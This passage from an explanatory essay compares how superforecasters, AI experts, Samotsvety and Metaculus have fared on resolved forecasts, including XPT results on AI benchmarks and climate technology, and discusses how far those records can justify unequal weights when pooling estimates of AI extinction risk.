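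A simpler explanation than better judgment about AI is that higher scorers may have known more about what other participants thought. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, which lowered their scores. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may already have known each other's views.

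The 2025 paper offers another reason to doubt the high estimates. The worried participants gave unusually high forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, where their answers could soon be checked. Karger, Rosenberg and their co-authors think this fits people who look for evidence to confirm their views when there is less risk of being proved wrong. But people who sincerely expect dangerous AI to arrive in a few decades would show the same pattern.

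### What the first results show

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all of which had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce.

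The averages hide opposite results in two fields. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| AI result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
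| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but the superforecasters were much further off. In climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts made the larger errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured from the air and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. On these questions, the experts in each field expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.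 The AI results alone therefore don't prove that experts are better judges of their own field.

Even weights based only on the AI results would not change the pooled estimate of the two XPT groups very much. One way to turn a record into weights is to start with equal weights and multiply each group's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. If the four results are treated as one event, using the average probabilities in the table, the AI experts get 72% of the weight. If they are treated as four independent events, the experts get more than 98%. The arithmetic mean of the two extinction estimates is 1.7% with equal weights, 2.3% with the first set of weights and 3.0% with the second. The first set of weights is more reasonable because all four results reflect the same rapid progress in AI.

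A group can also predict the pace of AI progress accurately and still misjudge how dangerous AI is. In the survey after the XPT, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, but even assuming it arrived by then, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%. Correcting their timelines would therefore leave most of the gap between their estimate and Samotsvety's.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether participants who were more accurate on the resolved questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting participants by near-term accuracy would therefore leave the XPT's estimates roughly where they are, while weighting them by reciprocal score would make the estimates several times lower. Of these two measures of quality, only near-term accuracy is judged against real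 events. But 38 questions on several subjects measure skill only roughly, so the test could easily have missed a weak correlation.

### Contests and platforms

Results from forecasting contests seem to slightly favour higher estimates. In a discussion of the XPT, a commenter listed four forecasters that Scott Alexander had singled out after his 2023 contest, mostly for doing well two years in a row: Samotsvety, Metaculus, possibly Peter Wildeford and possibly Ezra Karger. The first three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, and the commenter didn't know Karger's estimate.

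The commenter acknowledged that the sample is tiny and that the forecasters come from overlapping communities. Metaculus and Samotsvety also differed on AI risk by a factor of about ten in 2022, so their success in the same contest can't show which of them is right. But it is a reason to give Metaculus more weight than Lifland did, at least on questions that resolve within a year.

Metaculus has also tested quality weighting on its own users. In 2022, it published two figures for each question, a community prediction and a "Metaculus prediction" that gave more weight to users with better records. Lifland quoted their average logarithmic scores, on which higher is better:

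| Questions and time of forecast | Weighted by record | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, at resolution | 0.438 | 0.426 |
| Yes-or-no questions, over the whole period | 0.280 | 0.261 |
| Numerical questions, at resolution | 2.19 | 2.12 |
| Numerical questions, over the whole period | 1.57 | 1.55 |

The weighted prediction did slightly better than the community prediction in every comparison. On yes-or-no questions at resolution, the gain of 0.012 means that where the community gave the correct answer 70%, the weighted prediction typically gave it a little under 71%. These users had long records on the same platform, and quality weighting should work best under those conditions.

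On extinction questions, a good record doesn't guarantee a careful forecast. With a logarithmic score, someone who believes the probability is p and reports q expects to score:

p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

A forecaster's expected score is highest when they report the probability they believe. But if humanity goes extinct, nobody receives a score, so only the score for survival counts. That score is highest for a forecast of zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Some Metaculus users have joked about forecasting low for this reason.

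The incentive to report zero is tiny, however. A user who believes the risk is 3% would gain 0.03 points by doing so, and not until 2100. The larger problem is that users also gain little from working hard on the question. The XPT at least gave its participants a reason to think about each other's arguments, by offering prizes they could collect in their lifetimes.

### How much weight a record can support

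Waiting for the outcome would hardly help to rank the sources. Astral Codex Ten notes that humanity's survival to 2100 would barely show whether 3% or 0.4% was the better estimate. The AI experts gave survival a 97% chance and the superforecasters gave it 99.6%, so if the two groups started with equal weights, survival would shift them only to 49.3% for the experts and 50.7% for the superforecasters. Even between Samotsvety and the superforecasters, a century without an AI takeover or extinction would shift equal weights only to 43% for Samotsvety and 57% for the superforecasters.

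If two sources make independent errors and neither is biased, the best weights are proportional to one divided by the square of each source's typical error. Giving Samotsvety three times the superforecasters' weight therefore assumes that the superforecasters' typical error is √3, or about 1.7, times as large as Samotsvety's. In Lifland's Ukraine example, his forecast was off by 55 percentage points and the superforecasters' by 84, a ratio of only 1.5, even though he picked that one question because the superforecasters had done badly on it.

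Members of the public who answered the same questions as the XPT's participants scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the third percentile. A poll of a general audience, such as the Harvard book-talk survey, should therefore count for much less than a panel of forecasters or experts, or be left out.

The record also supports using groups instead of individuals. The median of the XPT participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts. This is a reason to doubt Lifland's ranking, which puts individuals first. However, he meant a few people who had studied the subject for a long time, while the XPT result compares the group with a typical participant.

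Nothing in the record justifies weighting superforecasters, AI experts and small teams as unequally as three to one. Equal weights therefore remain the starting point, and anyone who strongly prefers one group could reasonably give it at most twice the weight of another. In the example with two sources, that limit keeps the arithmetic mean between 8.6% and 16.8%, which is still a wide range. Anyone who uses unequal weights should also publish the result with the weights reversed.

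More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One of them, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, could change the weights considerably. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. On this question alone, the experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' should rise ninefold if he does and fall by only 8% if he doesn't.
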